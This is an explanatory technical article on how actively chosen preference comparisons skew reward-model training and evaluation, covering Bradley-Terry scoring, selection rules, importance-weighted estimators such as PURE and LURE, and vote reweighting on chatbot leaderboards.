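# Sampling Bias from Actively Selected Preference Data

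## How a learner chooses its own preference questions

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what people want from the choices they make between options. Its best-known use is in training chatbots, where annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In active preference learning, the program also picks which pairs the annotators see, usually those whose outcome it predicts least well. This can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but the resulting sample isn't random. It overrepresents difficult and odd comparisons and underrepresents easy, ordinary ones, although the finished system will mostly handle ordinary cases. Statisticians call this sampling bias. Its effects range from none to a model that predicts people's preferences wrongly with high confidence.

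### From two answers to a reward model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. A query is a single question about which answer is better, put to a person or a stand-in judge. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, describe a query in chatbot training as a prompt and two distinct responses.

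Annotators' choices cover only the answers they compared. To score new answers, engineers use those choices to train a reward model, which gives any output a number for how good it is. They commonly build it by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a small component that produces a single score.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it assumes

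$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring $A$ equal $A$'s score minus $B$'s. If the scores are equal, the chance of preferring $A$ is 50%. It rises to 73% if $A$ leads by 1 and 95% if $A$ leads by 3. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences matter.

Training then adjusts the scores until the recorded choices look probable. If $y_i^w$ is the preferred answer in comparison $i$ and $y_i^l$ the rejected one, the training loss over $n$ comparisons is

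$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^w) - r(x_i, y_i^l)\big).$$

A comparison that the reward model predicts correctly with 95% confidence adds about 0.05 to the sum, while one that it gets wrong with the same confidence adds about 3. The average covers only the comparisons in the dataset, not the cases the reward model will be used on later, so whoever chooses the comparisons also determines which mistakes training does most to correct.

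In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a further stage of training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, but its loss still uses the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Why not ask at random?

Annotators cost money, and many randomly chosen comparisons give the learner very little information. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the analogy of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, where the result is almost no evidence of how good either player is. When the score is a weighted sum of features, the information that one comparison carries about the weights (its Fisher information) is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. That product is 0.25 for an even match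 and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time.

A comparison is also more informative when the two answers differ more in their features, so a pair of near-copies teaches the learner little even if they are evenly matched. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from lettuce and cucumbers expresses a positive or a negative sentiment. The annotator reveals something about what they value by choosing between "positive" and "Neutral.", but almost nothing by choosing between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

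Three studies found that a learner needs fewer preference labels when it chooses its own questions. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested a selection method on human judgments of summaries. It needed 33% fewer labels than random choice on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which lay outside the training data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model in place of human annotators, matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotations. Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, needed fewer than 20,000 simulated choices to match ordinary RLHF on 200,000, though part of that gain came from updating the chatbot continuously rather than from the choice of questions.

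The savings are far from guaranteed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty-based selection of pairs with random selection in DPO training on fresh chatbot answers. The uncertainty-based method brought a negligible gain in win rate, and each cycle of querying and updating took about twenty times as long.

### The loop and its selection rules

Most active methods share one loop:

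1. Engineers assemble a pool, the set of unlabelled candidate queries. Melikidze and colleagues filled theirs by having 30 open-weight language models answer every prompt.
2. A selection rule gives each candidate a value and picks the highest. (The literature also says "acquisition function".)
3. A person or a judge answers the query.
4. The reward model trains again, now with the new answer included.
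5. The selection rule recomputes its values with the updated reward model and picks the next query.

In practice, the loop runs in batches. Asghari and colleagues take 64 prompts at a time, generate 16 answers to each, and send one of the 120 possible pairs per prompt for labeling. Even with batching, every query after the first round depends on the preference labels from earlier rounds.

The simplest selection rule is predictive uncertainty. The learner chooses pairs for which the predicted answer has high entropy, $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that one response is preferred to the other. Entropy peaks at $p=0.5$, so these pairs are near-ties. A variant selects prompts instead of pairs, based on how much the language model's own answers to each prompt vary. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) state in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*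 that this skews training towards prompts on which the model is less certain.

Ensemble disagreement requires several reward models trained on the same answers, each from a different random start. The next query is the pair on which their predictions vary most. Asghari and colleagues limit the compute this takes by attaching 100 small networks to one shared language model. They measure disagreement as the variance of the 100 predicted choice probabilities.

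Expected information gain is the Bayesian version of the idea. A Bayesian learner holds a posterior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible reward functions after seeing the answers so far. The rule picks the query whose answer should shrink the uncertainty in that posterior the most. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, showed that this quantity equals

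$$H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p_\theta\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p_\theta\big],$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the possible reward functions, $p_\theta$ is the choice probability under each, and $H$ is entropy. The left-hand term is the total unpredictability of the answer. The right-hand term is the part that would remain even if the learner knew the reward function, because people are not perfectly consistent.

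An example from *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a Stanford lecture by Truong, shows how predictive uncertainty and the Bayesian rule can select different queries. Take two equally probable reward functions. They predict choice probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for query 1, and 0.4 and 0.5 for query 2. The averages are 0.7 and 0.45, so predictive uncertainty selects query 2, whose average is closer to 0.5. But the two predictions differ more for query 1, which has an expected information gain of about 0.035 bits, against 0.007 for query 2, so the Bayesian rule selects query 1. Houlsby and colleagues worried that a rule based only on total unpredictability can keep selecting borderline or noisy cases where another answer is uninformative.

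Some rules avoid near-ties. Shen and colleagues describe a maximum-difference rule, which selects the pairs whose predicted scores differ most, and the two new rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose also favor pairs with large quality gaps. Whether a sample overrepresents near-ties or large gaps therefore depends on the rule.

### The questions asked and the cases that matter

Comparing two distributions shows the learner's sampling bias. The query distribution is how often the learner asks each kind of query. The target distribution is how often each kind of case arises where the reward model will be used. If the learner chooses queries at random from a pool that mirrors real use, the two distributions match apart from chance differences.

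Suppose instead that the rule prefers near-ties and unusual prompts. The figures below are invented. They assume a large pool that matches the target exactly, so the selection rule alone causes the drift.

| Kind of comparison | Target share | Relative chance of selection | Query share | Query share ÷ target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, clear winner | 60% | 1 | 24% | 0.4 |
| Ordinary prompt, near-tie | 25% | 4 | 40% | 1.6 |
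| Unusual prompt, clear winner | 10% | 3 | 12% | 1.2 |
| Unusual prompt, near-tie | 5% | 12 | 24% | 4.8 |

Near-ties make up 30% of real use but 64% of the learner's queries. Unusual prompts make up 15% of real use and 36% of the queries. Ordinary prompts with a clear winner are the most common case in real use, but they supply fewer than a quarter of the answers.

Real selection rules do produce lopsided samples. Melo and colleagues found that when plain expected information gain was used to select prompts from the Reddit data, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, because some posts were chosen repeatedly. But the skew doesn't necessarily affect every feature. *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) tested entropy-based selection in text classification and found no evidence that it skewed the samples toward some categories.

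A pool can also be unrepresentative before any selection starts, if its prompts come from an old log or a narrow group of users. Random selection reproduces this problem because it only guarantees a fair sample of the pool.

### Three different things called bias

Writers on this subject use "bias" to mean an unrepresentative sample, an estimator whose average is wrong, or a posterior concentrated on the wrong answer. Switching between these meanings without saying so causes much confusion.

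The table shows that the questions the learner asked are an unrepresentative sample. This does not by itself imply any mistake.

An estimator is biased when its average over many repetitions differs from the quantity it is meant to estimate. Suppose a fitted reward model agrees with annotators on 95%, 60%, 90% and 55% of fresh comparisons in the four rows of the table, from top to bottom. Weighted by the target shares, its accuracy is 84%. A plain average over actively chosen comparisons is about 71%, and adding a million more comparisons chosen the same way would not close the gap. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, call this statistical bias. They distinguish it from overfitting bias, which makes a model look more accurate than it is when it is tested on its own training data, and which also occurs under random selection.

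Evaluating a model on selected points can make it look better or worse than it is. To isolate this effect, *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) placed labelled points at set distances from the boundary between two classes. Points close to the boundary resemble those that uncertainty sampling selects. Points far from it are easy to classify, so an average over only those points makes the model look better than it is.

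As answers accumulate, the learner's posterior narrows, and it can narrow around a reward function that performs worse on the target cases than another the learner could have learned. This is an error in the posterior itself rather than in the evaluation of the learner's performance.

An unrepresentative sample does not necessarily cause either of the other two. If the reward model were right 84% of the time in every row of the table, the plain average would still be 84% despite the skew. Where accuracy varies, engineers who know each query's selection probability can correct the average with importance weights, which give each answer the share it would have in a representative sample.

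*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how the choice of points affects the posterior. The true relation is a parabola plus noise, and the learner sees points from only part of the range. A learner that assumes a parabola of unknown steepness can estimate the steepness from that part and predict the unseen part well. The location of the points causes errors only when the learner's model is misspecified, as it is here if the learner assumes a straight line.

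The same sample can produce a good reward model but a misleading estimate of its accuracy. People's choices on near-ties are nearly random, so even a perfect reward model would agree with annotators less often on a sample with many near-ties than in ordinary use.

Here, active learning bias means the error in an estimate or a trained model that arises because the query distribution differs from the target distribution. A skewed sample that causes no such error does not count as bias.

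### Errors in the answers themselves

Annotators also make mistakes and disagree, and they would do so even on a perfectly representative sample of questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people make preference judgments under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity. An annotator may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%.

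Still, selection can bring out errors that would otherwise have cancelled. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, study language models that answer in place of people. Let $\delta(z)$ be the judge's probability of preferring the first answer in comparison $z$ minus the human probability, let $X(z)$ be the difference in features between the two answers, and let $\omega(z)$ be the ratio in the last column of the table, taken relative to a reference distribution $\nu$. The pull that the judge's errors exert on the fitted reward is then

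$$b_{\text{queries}} = b_\nu + \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\omega(z)-1)\,\delta(z)\,X(z)\big],$$

where $b_\nu = \mathbb{E}_\nu[\delta(z)X(z)]$ is the pull under the reference distribution. With a faultless judge, $\delta$ is zero and no amount of selection matters here. With no shift in the questions, $\omega$ is 1 and the added term vanishes. It takes both to do the harm.

Suppose a judge overrates longer answers by ten percentage points on coding prompts and underrates them by ten on poetry prompts. With an even mix of prompts, the errors cancel out. If the selection rule scores coding prompts as more informative and selects them 80% of the time, the average error becomes six points in favour of longer answers. The reward model then learns to score longer answers too highly, even though the judge's bias on each type of prompt hasn't changed.

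## Why chosen comparisons misstate a reward model's error, and the weights that correct it

Averaging a reward model's errors over queries that a selection rule picked usually misstates how well the model predicts people's choices, even if the model itself is fine. Engineers may still use this average because a separate random test set requires extra labels. To isolate the problem, suppose that the reward model is fixed and that none of the test answers were used to train it. Testing a model on its own training answers would add overfitting bias, which reweighting doesn't remove.

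### Population risk, pool risk and the plain average

Let $\ell_n$ be the reward model's loss on comparison $n$, calculated with the same formula as in training. The engineer could average this loss over the target distribution, over the $N$ comparisons in the pool, or over the $M$ queries $i_1, \dots, i_M$ that the rule picked:

$$r=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell],\qquad \hat R=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \ell_n,\qquad \tilde R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M \ell_{i_m}.$$

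The engineer wants to know the population risk $r$. The pool risk $\hat R$ is a good substitute if the pool is a large random sample from the target distribution, but computing it requires labelling the whole pool. The plain average $\tilde R$ uses only the labels the engineer already has.

Suppose the rule picks comparison $n$ with probability $q_n$. The expected loss on that query differs from the pool risk by

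$$\sum_n q_n\ell_n-\hat R=\sum_n\Big(q_n-\frac1N\Big)\ell_n=N\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,\ell),$$

where the covariance runs over the pool. The plain average therefore comes out too high if the rule favours comparisons with a high loss and too low if it favours comparisons with a low loss. It is right on average if selection has nothing to do with loss.

Most rules for choosing comparisons favour near-ties, which tend to have high losses. A perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.69 when people are evenly split, but 0.20 when 95% of them choose the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues tested fixed models, including a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, and found that the plain average of the losses overstated the error. The overstatement was small on pictures of clothing. Choosing comparisons with large quality gaps would tend to make the average understate the error instead.

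Researchers mostly ignore the problem. Farquhar and colleagues informally checked the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that cite a well-known 2017 study of active learning on images. Only two mentioned that the estimator was biased, and neither corrected the bias.

### One draw from a pool of ten

Take a pool of ten comparisons. The reward model has a loss of 0.2 on eight easy ones and 1.0 on two hard ones, so the pool risk is $(8\times0.2+2\times1.0)/10=0.36$. The learner draws one query, picking each hard comparison with probability 0.3 and each easy one with probability 0.05. The query is hard 60% of the time, and the plain estimate averages

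$$0.6\times1.0+0.4\times0.2=0.68,$$

which is nearly twice the true figure.

The correction multiplies the observed loss by the importance weight $1/(Nq)$, here $1/(10q)$. A uniform draw would pick each comparison with probability 0.1. The learner picks a hard one three times as often as that, so its weight is 1/3. It picks an easy one half as often, so its weight is 2. The weighted loss is 0.333 after a hard draw and 0.4 after an easy one, with an average of

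$$0.6\times0.333+0.4\times0.4=0.36.$$

The selection probabilities always cancel in this way, because $\sum_n q_n\cdot\ell_n/(Nq_n)=\frac1N\sum_n\ell_n$.

Here the weights also make the estimate vary much less. Its standard deviation is 0.03 with the weights and 0.39 without them, while a uniformly random draw would give 0.32. This is because comparisons with high losses have low weights, so the product of loss and weight hardly varies.

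That depends on the rule correctly identifying the hard comparisons. Suppose the reward model is confidently wrong about the two hard ones, so the rule classifies them as easy and picks each with probability 0.02, against 0.12 for each of the others. The weighted estimate still averages 0.36, but it is 0.17 in 96% of draws and 5.0 in the remaining 4%. An unbiased estimator with that much spread is of little use until the sample is large.

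### Two draws, and why the obvious weights fail

Learners don't usually request a label for the same comparison twice, so a comparison leaves the pool once someone has labelled it. This makes the simple correction biased. In the second round, the loss weighted by $1/(Nq)$ averages one tenth of the total loss of the nine remaining comparisons, which leaves out the share of the one removed. If the learner drew a hard comparison first, the second weighted loss averages $(3.6-1.0)/10=0.26$ instead of 0.36.

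The shortfall grows with every draw. Even if a learner picked uniformly at random until it had labeled all ten comparisons, these weighted losses would average about 0.20, not 0.36. Farquhar and colleagues point out that naive importance sampling isn't even consistent here, so its estimate doesn't approach the right answer as data accumulates.

Their repair is to add back the losses that the learner has already seen, which requires no guesswork because those labels are in hand. This gives the plain unbiased risk estimator, or PURE:

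$$\tilde R_{\text{PURE}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M a_m,\qquad a_m=\frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N\,q_m}+\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_{i_t}.$$

Here $q_m$ is the probability that the learner picked query $i_m$ at step $m$, given its earlier picks. The left-hand term of $a_m$ estimates the contribution of the comparisons still in the pool, and the right-hand term is the exact contribution of those already drawn. Each $a_m$ therefore has an expected value equal to the pool risk.

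However, PURE gives early losses more weight than late ones, because each loss appears again in every later $a_m$. If the learner picks uniformly and labels all ten comparisons in the pool, the first loss has a weight of 1.9 and the last a weight of 0.1, so the engineer still doesn't get the exact pool risk despite having every label.

The levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, repairs this. Since every $a_m$ is unbiased, so is any average of them with weights fixed in advance. Farquhar and colleagues chose the weights $c_m=\frac{N(N-M)}{(N-m)(N-m+1)}$, which rise with $m$ and sum to $M$. Collecting terms gives

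$$\tilde R_{\text{LURE}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M v_m\,\ell_{i_m},\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

The average value of $v_m$ is 1 at every step, so a query's position in the sequence no longer affects how much it counts on average. Under uniform selection, every weight is exactly 1 and LURE is the plain average. If the learner labels the whole pool, LURE equals the pool risk. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the selection probabilities, LURE's variance is no higher than PURE's.

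The table extends the example to two draws. After the first draw, the learner rescales the remaining selection probabilities so that they sum to 1. If it draws a hard comparison first, the other hard one then has probability $0.3/0.7=0.43$ and each easy one has $0.05/0.7=0.07$.

| Comparisons drawn | Chance | Plain average | Naive weights | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, then hard | 26% | 1.000 | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
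| Hard, then easy | 34% | 0.600 | 0.307 | 0.357 | 0.359 |
| Easy, then hard | 25% | 0.600 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.365 |
| Easy, then easy | 15% | 0.200 | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Average over all draws | | 0.644 | 0.326 | 0.360 | 0.360 |

In the "hard, then easy" row, the LURE weights are 0.407 and 1.556, so the estimate is $(0.407\times1.0+1.556\times0.2)/2=0.359$.

Drawing with replacement would avoid all this, since the pool would never shrink. Farquhar and colleagues reject it because the learner would have to retrain on duplicates.

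### The selection rule that would leave no variance

In the one-draw example, the weighted loss was 0.333 or 0.4. If the learner instead picks each comparison with probability proportional to its loss, a hard one has $q=1.0/3.6$ and an easy one has $q=0.2/3.6$. Then $\ell/(10q)$ is 0.36 whichever it draws, and the variance is zero. Farquhar and colleagues proved this in general for losses that are never negative. If

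$$q^*_m(n)=\frac{\ell_n}{\sum_{k\ \text{unlabelled}}\ell_k},$$

then PURE and LURE both equal the pool risk exactly, after any number of draws.

No one can apply this rule exactly, because it requires losses that are unknown until the comparisons are labeled, but engineers can use it as a target. Predictive entropy, for example, is the expected loss on a comparison under the reward model's own probabilities, so picking comparisons in proportion to entropy comes close to the ideal if those probabilities are accurate. It does badly on comparisons where the model is confidently wrong, because these have a high loss but a low chance of selection.

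The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues fit this. When they fitted a straight line to curved data using a crude geometric selection rule, the weighted estimates were right on average but varied a lot. With the digit classifier, they picked images by a randomised version of expected information gain. The weighted estimates were again unbiased, and they varied about as much as the plain average or less. They conclude that LURE has little downside when testing a finished model. The same weights often don't help when training neural networks.

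### Queries with no chance of selection

These estimators work only if every unlabelled query has some chance of selection, a requirement known as full support. The bias from breaking it follows from the same cancellation. Let $I$ be the set of comparisons that the rule never picks. The sum over possible draws then skips them:

$$\sum_{n\notin I}q_n\cdot\frac{\ell_n}{Nq_n}=\frac1N\sum_{n\notin I}\ell_n=\hat R-\frac1N\sum_{n\in I}\ell_n.$$

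If the learner never picks certain comparisons, the weighted estimate is too low by their total loss divided by the size of the pool. In the example, a learner that never picks an easy comparison gets a weighted estimate of 0.20. The missing 0.16 is the eight losses of 0.2 divided by ten. The true average is 0.36, so the weighted estimate is much too low, while the plain average of 1.0 is much too high.

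The data don't show how large this error is, because it consists entirely of losses that nobody observed. It may be small enough to accept if the ignored comparisons really are easy, but it can be large if they include cases where the reward model is confidently wrong.

The usual selection rules break the requirement because they always take the highest-scoring candidate, which gives every other candidate a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to randomise such a rule. One is to use a softmax, which turns the scores $s_n$ into probabilities proportional to $e^{s_n/\tau}$, where a higher temperature $\tau$ spreads the picks more evenly. The other is to pick uniformly at random with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise take the top candidate.

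A softmax makes every probability positive, but some may be so small that their weights run into the thousands. The random fraction gives every unlabelled candidate a probability of at least $\varepsilon/N$, so no weight $1/(Nq)$ can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. Farquhar and colleagues also assume a lower bound of this kind when they prove that PURE and LURE converge to the population risk.

Even with a floor, the estimate can be imprecise. If the learner in the example takes one particular hard comparison 90% of the time and picks uniformly otherwise, that comparison has a probability of 0.91 and a weight of 0.11, while each of the other nine has a probability of 0.01 and a weight of 10. The estimate still averages 0.36, but its standard deviation is about 1.1, more than three times that of a single uniform draw. A selection rule with graded probabilities is much better for measuring error than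 one that is nearly deterministic.

All of this assumes that the engineer recorded each comparison's selection probability when the learner picked it. If not, the engineer may be able to use weights by category instead. *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ideal weight for any biased sample is the ratio of the target probability to the sampling probability. If the two distributions differ only in how common each category is, the weight is the category's target share divided by its share of the sample. For the earlier table of four kinds of comparison, that gives a weight of 2.5 to ordinary prompts with a clear winner and 0.21 to unusual near-ties. These weights correct the measured accuracy from 71% to 84%.

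Weighting by category assumes that the sampled queries in each category are typical of it. A selection rule that picks the hardest comparisons in every category violates this assumption, and the weights can't correct for it. Vogel and colleagues also find that their error bounds grow without limit as any category's share of the sample approaches zero, which is the full-support problem again.

### Queries that arrive one at a time

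Some learners have no pool. A chatbot company, for instance, might watch prompts arrive from users and decide for each one whether to pay for a comparison. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, gave a method for such streams:

1. An unlabelled case $x_t$ arrives.
2. The learner computes a probability $p_t$ of asking about it, using the case itself and everything seen so far.
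3. The learner flips a coin that comes up heads with probability $p_t$. On heads ($Q_t=1$) it requests the label $y_t$ and stores the case with weight $1/p_t$. On tails ($Q_t=0$) it moves on.
4. The learner chooses the model with the lowest weighted loss on the stored cases.

A case that had only a 5% chance of a query counts as 20 cases, standing in for the 19 similar ones that the learner would typically have let pass. After $T$ cases, the estimated loss of a model $h$ is

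$$L_T(h)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell\big(h(x_t),y_t\big).$$

The sum is divided by all $T$ cases, including those without a label. The coin flip doesn't depend on the unseen label, so $Q_t/p_t$ averages to 1 whatever that label is, and $L_T(h)$ averages to the true loss $L(h)$. Streams don't need a correction like LURE, because each new case comes from the same distribution and earlier queries don't remove anything from it. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) states that the weighted error is unbiased for any way of setting $p_t$, as long as $p_t$ is always above zero.

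The guarantee needs slightly more, namely a fixed floor $p_{\min}$ under all the probabilities. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the learner chooses from a finite set $H$ of models. Then a standard inequality for sums of this kind shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in $H$ satisfies

$$|L_T(h)-L(h)|\le\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)\big)}{T}}.$$

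The bound holds for all the models at once, so it also holds for whichever one the learner chooses. As the stream grows, the estimated and true losses converge, so the learner's choice ends up as good as the best model in $H$. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes this as convergence to the same solution as random sampling. The guarantee means that the learner's choice of questions won't lead it to settle on the wrong model, but not that it will need fewer labels. Halving the floor $p_{\min}$ quadruples the stream length needed for the same bound.

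Because $p_t$ depends on earlier answers, the stored cases aren't independent, which makes the theory harder. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives newer bounds for the same streaming method.

### How public leaderboards weight their votes

Chatbot leaderboards face the same problem on a large scale. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, the platform picks two anonymous models to answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site uses these votes to compute a Bradley-Terry score for each model.

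Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, proposed picking pairs in proportion to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for that pair. With equally noisy votes, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400. They then divided each vote's term in the Bradley-Terry loss by $\pi_t$, the probability with which the platform had picked that pair, and fitted the scores by minimising

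$$-\sum_{t}\frac{\log\sigma(s_t^w-s_t^l)}{\pi_t},$$

where $s_t^w$ and $s_t^l$ are the scores of the winner and the loser of battle $t$. The weights make the fit aim at the scores that would result if every pair of models met equally often.

The weights matter in the long run only because real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If they did, every pair's win rate would be consistent with the same set of scores, however often each pair was compared. But suppose chatbot A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. If all pairs meet equally often, the fitted scores are tied. If 80% of the battles are between A and B and the other two pairs split the rest equally, the unweighted fit puts A at about 0.17, C at 0 and B at −0.17. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more votes in the same proportions would not remove the difference.

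Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They simulated leaderboards of ten language models using real prompts and answers, with a reward model casting 10,000 votes per run in place of voters. For each of the 45 differences between two models' scores, they computed a 90% confidence interval and counted how often it contained the true difference. The table gives the result for the worst of the 45. Under every policy, the simulated platform picked a pair of models uniformly at random 10% of the time.

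| How the platform picks the other pairs | Coverage without weights | Coverage with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Among the five top-scoring models | 40% | 88% |
| Favouring models with similar scores | 50% | 87% |
| Favouring the top 30% of models | 72% | 88% |
| By Chiang and colleagues' rule | 88% | 88% |

Without weights, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time missed it more than half the time under the most selective policy. Chiang and colleagues' rule did no damage because it spreads votes almost evenly.

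Choosing pairs also still helped after weighting. In another test, Sargent and colleagues concentrated the battles on models that might still be the best. With weighted votes, they correctly certified the best model in 52% of runs, compared with 38% when they picked pairs at random. Adding predictions from language-model judges, with a correction for the judges' errors, raised this to 74%. They also proved that if the chance of picking some pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual rate, where quadrupling the votes halves the error.

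Arena's current practice is a simpler version of the 2024 proposal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) noted that the Bradley-Terry model assumes unbiased sampling. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena introduced an improved reweighting scheme on 23 July 2025, which weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. New models have few votes, and retired ones can't collect any more. The reweighting widened the confidence intervals and led to more ties in the rankings. LMArena's *Arena Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, includes the reweighting.

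Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that the site's policy as of April 2026 is to sample public models roughly uniformly, with extra battles for new and leading ones. It also says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena sets. This claim is slightly too strong, because a weighted fit approaches the right scores as votes accumulate only if every pair has a chance to meet. A model that Arena retired in 2024 never met one released in 2026, so there are no votes between them to reweight. For such pairs, the ranking depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption that results against shared opponents predict how the two models would compare.

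Weighting by pair also leaves the mix of prompts unchanged. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into about 10% of ordinary one-model chats. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. The new votes also favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. Reweighting pairs would not have removed these two biases, because they are in how people vote, so Arena corrected for them by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry fit.

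## When reweighting improves a trained reward model and when it harms it

Engineers can also put the LURE weights into the training loss, so that the reward model fits the target cases instead of the questions that the selection rule favoured. Farquhar and colleagues found that removing this bias from the loss improved the model when they fitted straight lines, but not when they trained neural networks.

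### A straight line and a digit classifier

Their linear regression used a pool of 101 points from a curve that no straight line fits, with 5 points in a remote cluster and 96 in two large ones. The selection rule favoured points far from those already picked, so it oversampled the remote cluster and pulled the unweighted line towards it. Over 1,000 runs, lines fitted with PURE or LURE weights had a lower error on the whole population than the unweighted line, and were close to the best possible line after only a few labels. A second rule, which took the most distant point 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, gave similar results.

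The neural network was a Bayesian image classifier with about 80,000 parameters. To make the digit data awkward, Farquhar and colleagues randomly labelled 10% of the training images and included 100 times as many zeros as nines. The learner started with 10 random images and added one at a time, choosing each with a randomised version of expected information gain. After every third image, they trained separate networks on the same labels with the plain loss, PURE and LURE.

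Over 45 runs, the weighted networks had slightly higher test loss and somewhat lower accuracy, although the weights removed the bias from the loss estimates without making them more variable. The weighted networks also did the same or slightly worse on pictures of clothing, on a balanced set of digits and with a different approximation to Bayesian inference. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

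### Two errors that may cancel

Farquhar and colleagues argue that overfitting makes the training loss too low while selecting hard cases makes it too high, so the two errors can offset each other.

Suppose a reward model's true loss is 0.50, but its loss on a representative training set might be 0.40 because it has overfitted. A training set that favours hard comparisons could raise the training loss to 0.50. Reweighting removes this increase but not the effect of overfitting, so the weighted training loss is 0.40, which understates the true loss.

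What the weights do then depends on which error is larger:

- If selection bias is much larger, removing it helps. Farquhar and colleagues measured this pattern in linear regression.
- If the two are similar in size and opposite in sign, removing one exposes the other. They found this for the digit classifier.
- If overfitting is much larger, the weights make little difference. This was closest to what they found on pictures of clothing.

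These measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it. Training minimises the loss, and adding 0.10 to every possible model's loss wouldn't change which model has the lowest. For the cancellation to produce a better model, hard cases must penalise overfitted models more than they penalise other models. Farquhar and colleagues suggest this when they call active learning an ad hoc form of regularisation, but the sizes of the two biases can't show that it happens.

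Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested the overfitting explanation on networks that overfit less. These networks average the predictions of shallower and deeper versions of themselves, and rely more on the shallow ones when data are scarce. If overfitting was the obstacle, the weights should have helped here. On nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions each, the weights made almost no difference to test performance.

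Murray and colleagues hypothesize that the weights reduce bias but increase variance, meaning how much the trained model changes from one sample to another. Variance always adds to the expected error, so on their account it can't cancel a bias. However, their test requires selection bias to be larger than overfitting bias, and they state in one place that it was and in another that it wasn't. Farquhar and colleagues reported lower variance, but that doesn't refute the hypothesis, because they measured how much the estimated loss of one fixed network varied, not how much trained networks differed.

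Farquhar and colleagues recommend using weights in training mainly when little overfitting is likely, when the selection probabilities are close to proportional to the losses, and when the data are very unbalanced. The weights matter less if the pool doesn't resemble the cases where the model will be used. Reward models usually start from large pretrained language models and learn from noisy preference labels, so the risk of overfitting is a reason not to weight their training data.

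Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, reports that removing the selection bias can also change which approximate Bayesian method appears to be best.

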